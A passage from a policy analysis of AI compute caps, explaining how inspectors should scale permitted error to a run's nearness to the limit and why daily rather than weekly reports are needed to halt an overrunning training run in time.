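The permitted error also has to change. A 2% materiality threshold makes sense for a total that the developer pays for by the tonne or the allowance, but for a single run the permitted error should depend on how close the run is to the limit. If a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the actual compute would have to be double the estimate to reach a limit of 10^24. If it plans 9.9 × 10^23, an overrun of about 1% is enough, so inspectors should spend most of their time on runs close to the limit.

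Inspectors must also check those runs often enough to stop them. Suppose Alder gets approval for 9 × 10^23 FLOP on 2,500 chips. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so they would finish the approved run after 10.4 days and reach the ceiling after 11.6 days if they kept running. With weekly reports, inspectors would see 6.05 × 10^23 FLOP on day 7 and 1.21 × 10^24 on day 14, by which time the run would already be illegal. Daily reports from the data centre would give them about a day to act, if they could order a shutdown without waiting for a court.

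Some developers may start updating one model continuously instead of training in separate runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers notify the authority when they commit to a training programme that they expect to exceed the threshold within a set period. Under a cap, the authority would have to keep a running total for the model and stop the updates when the total reached the limit.
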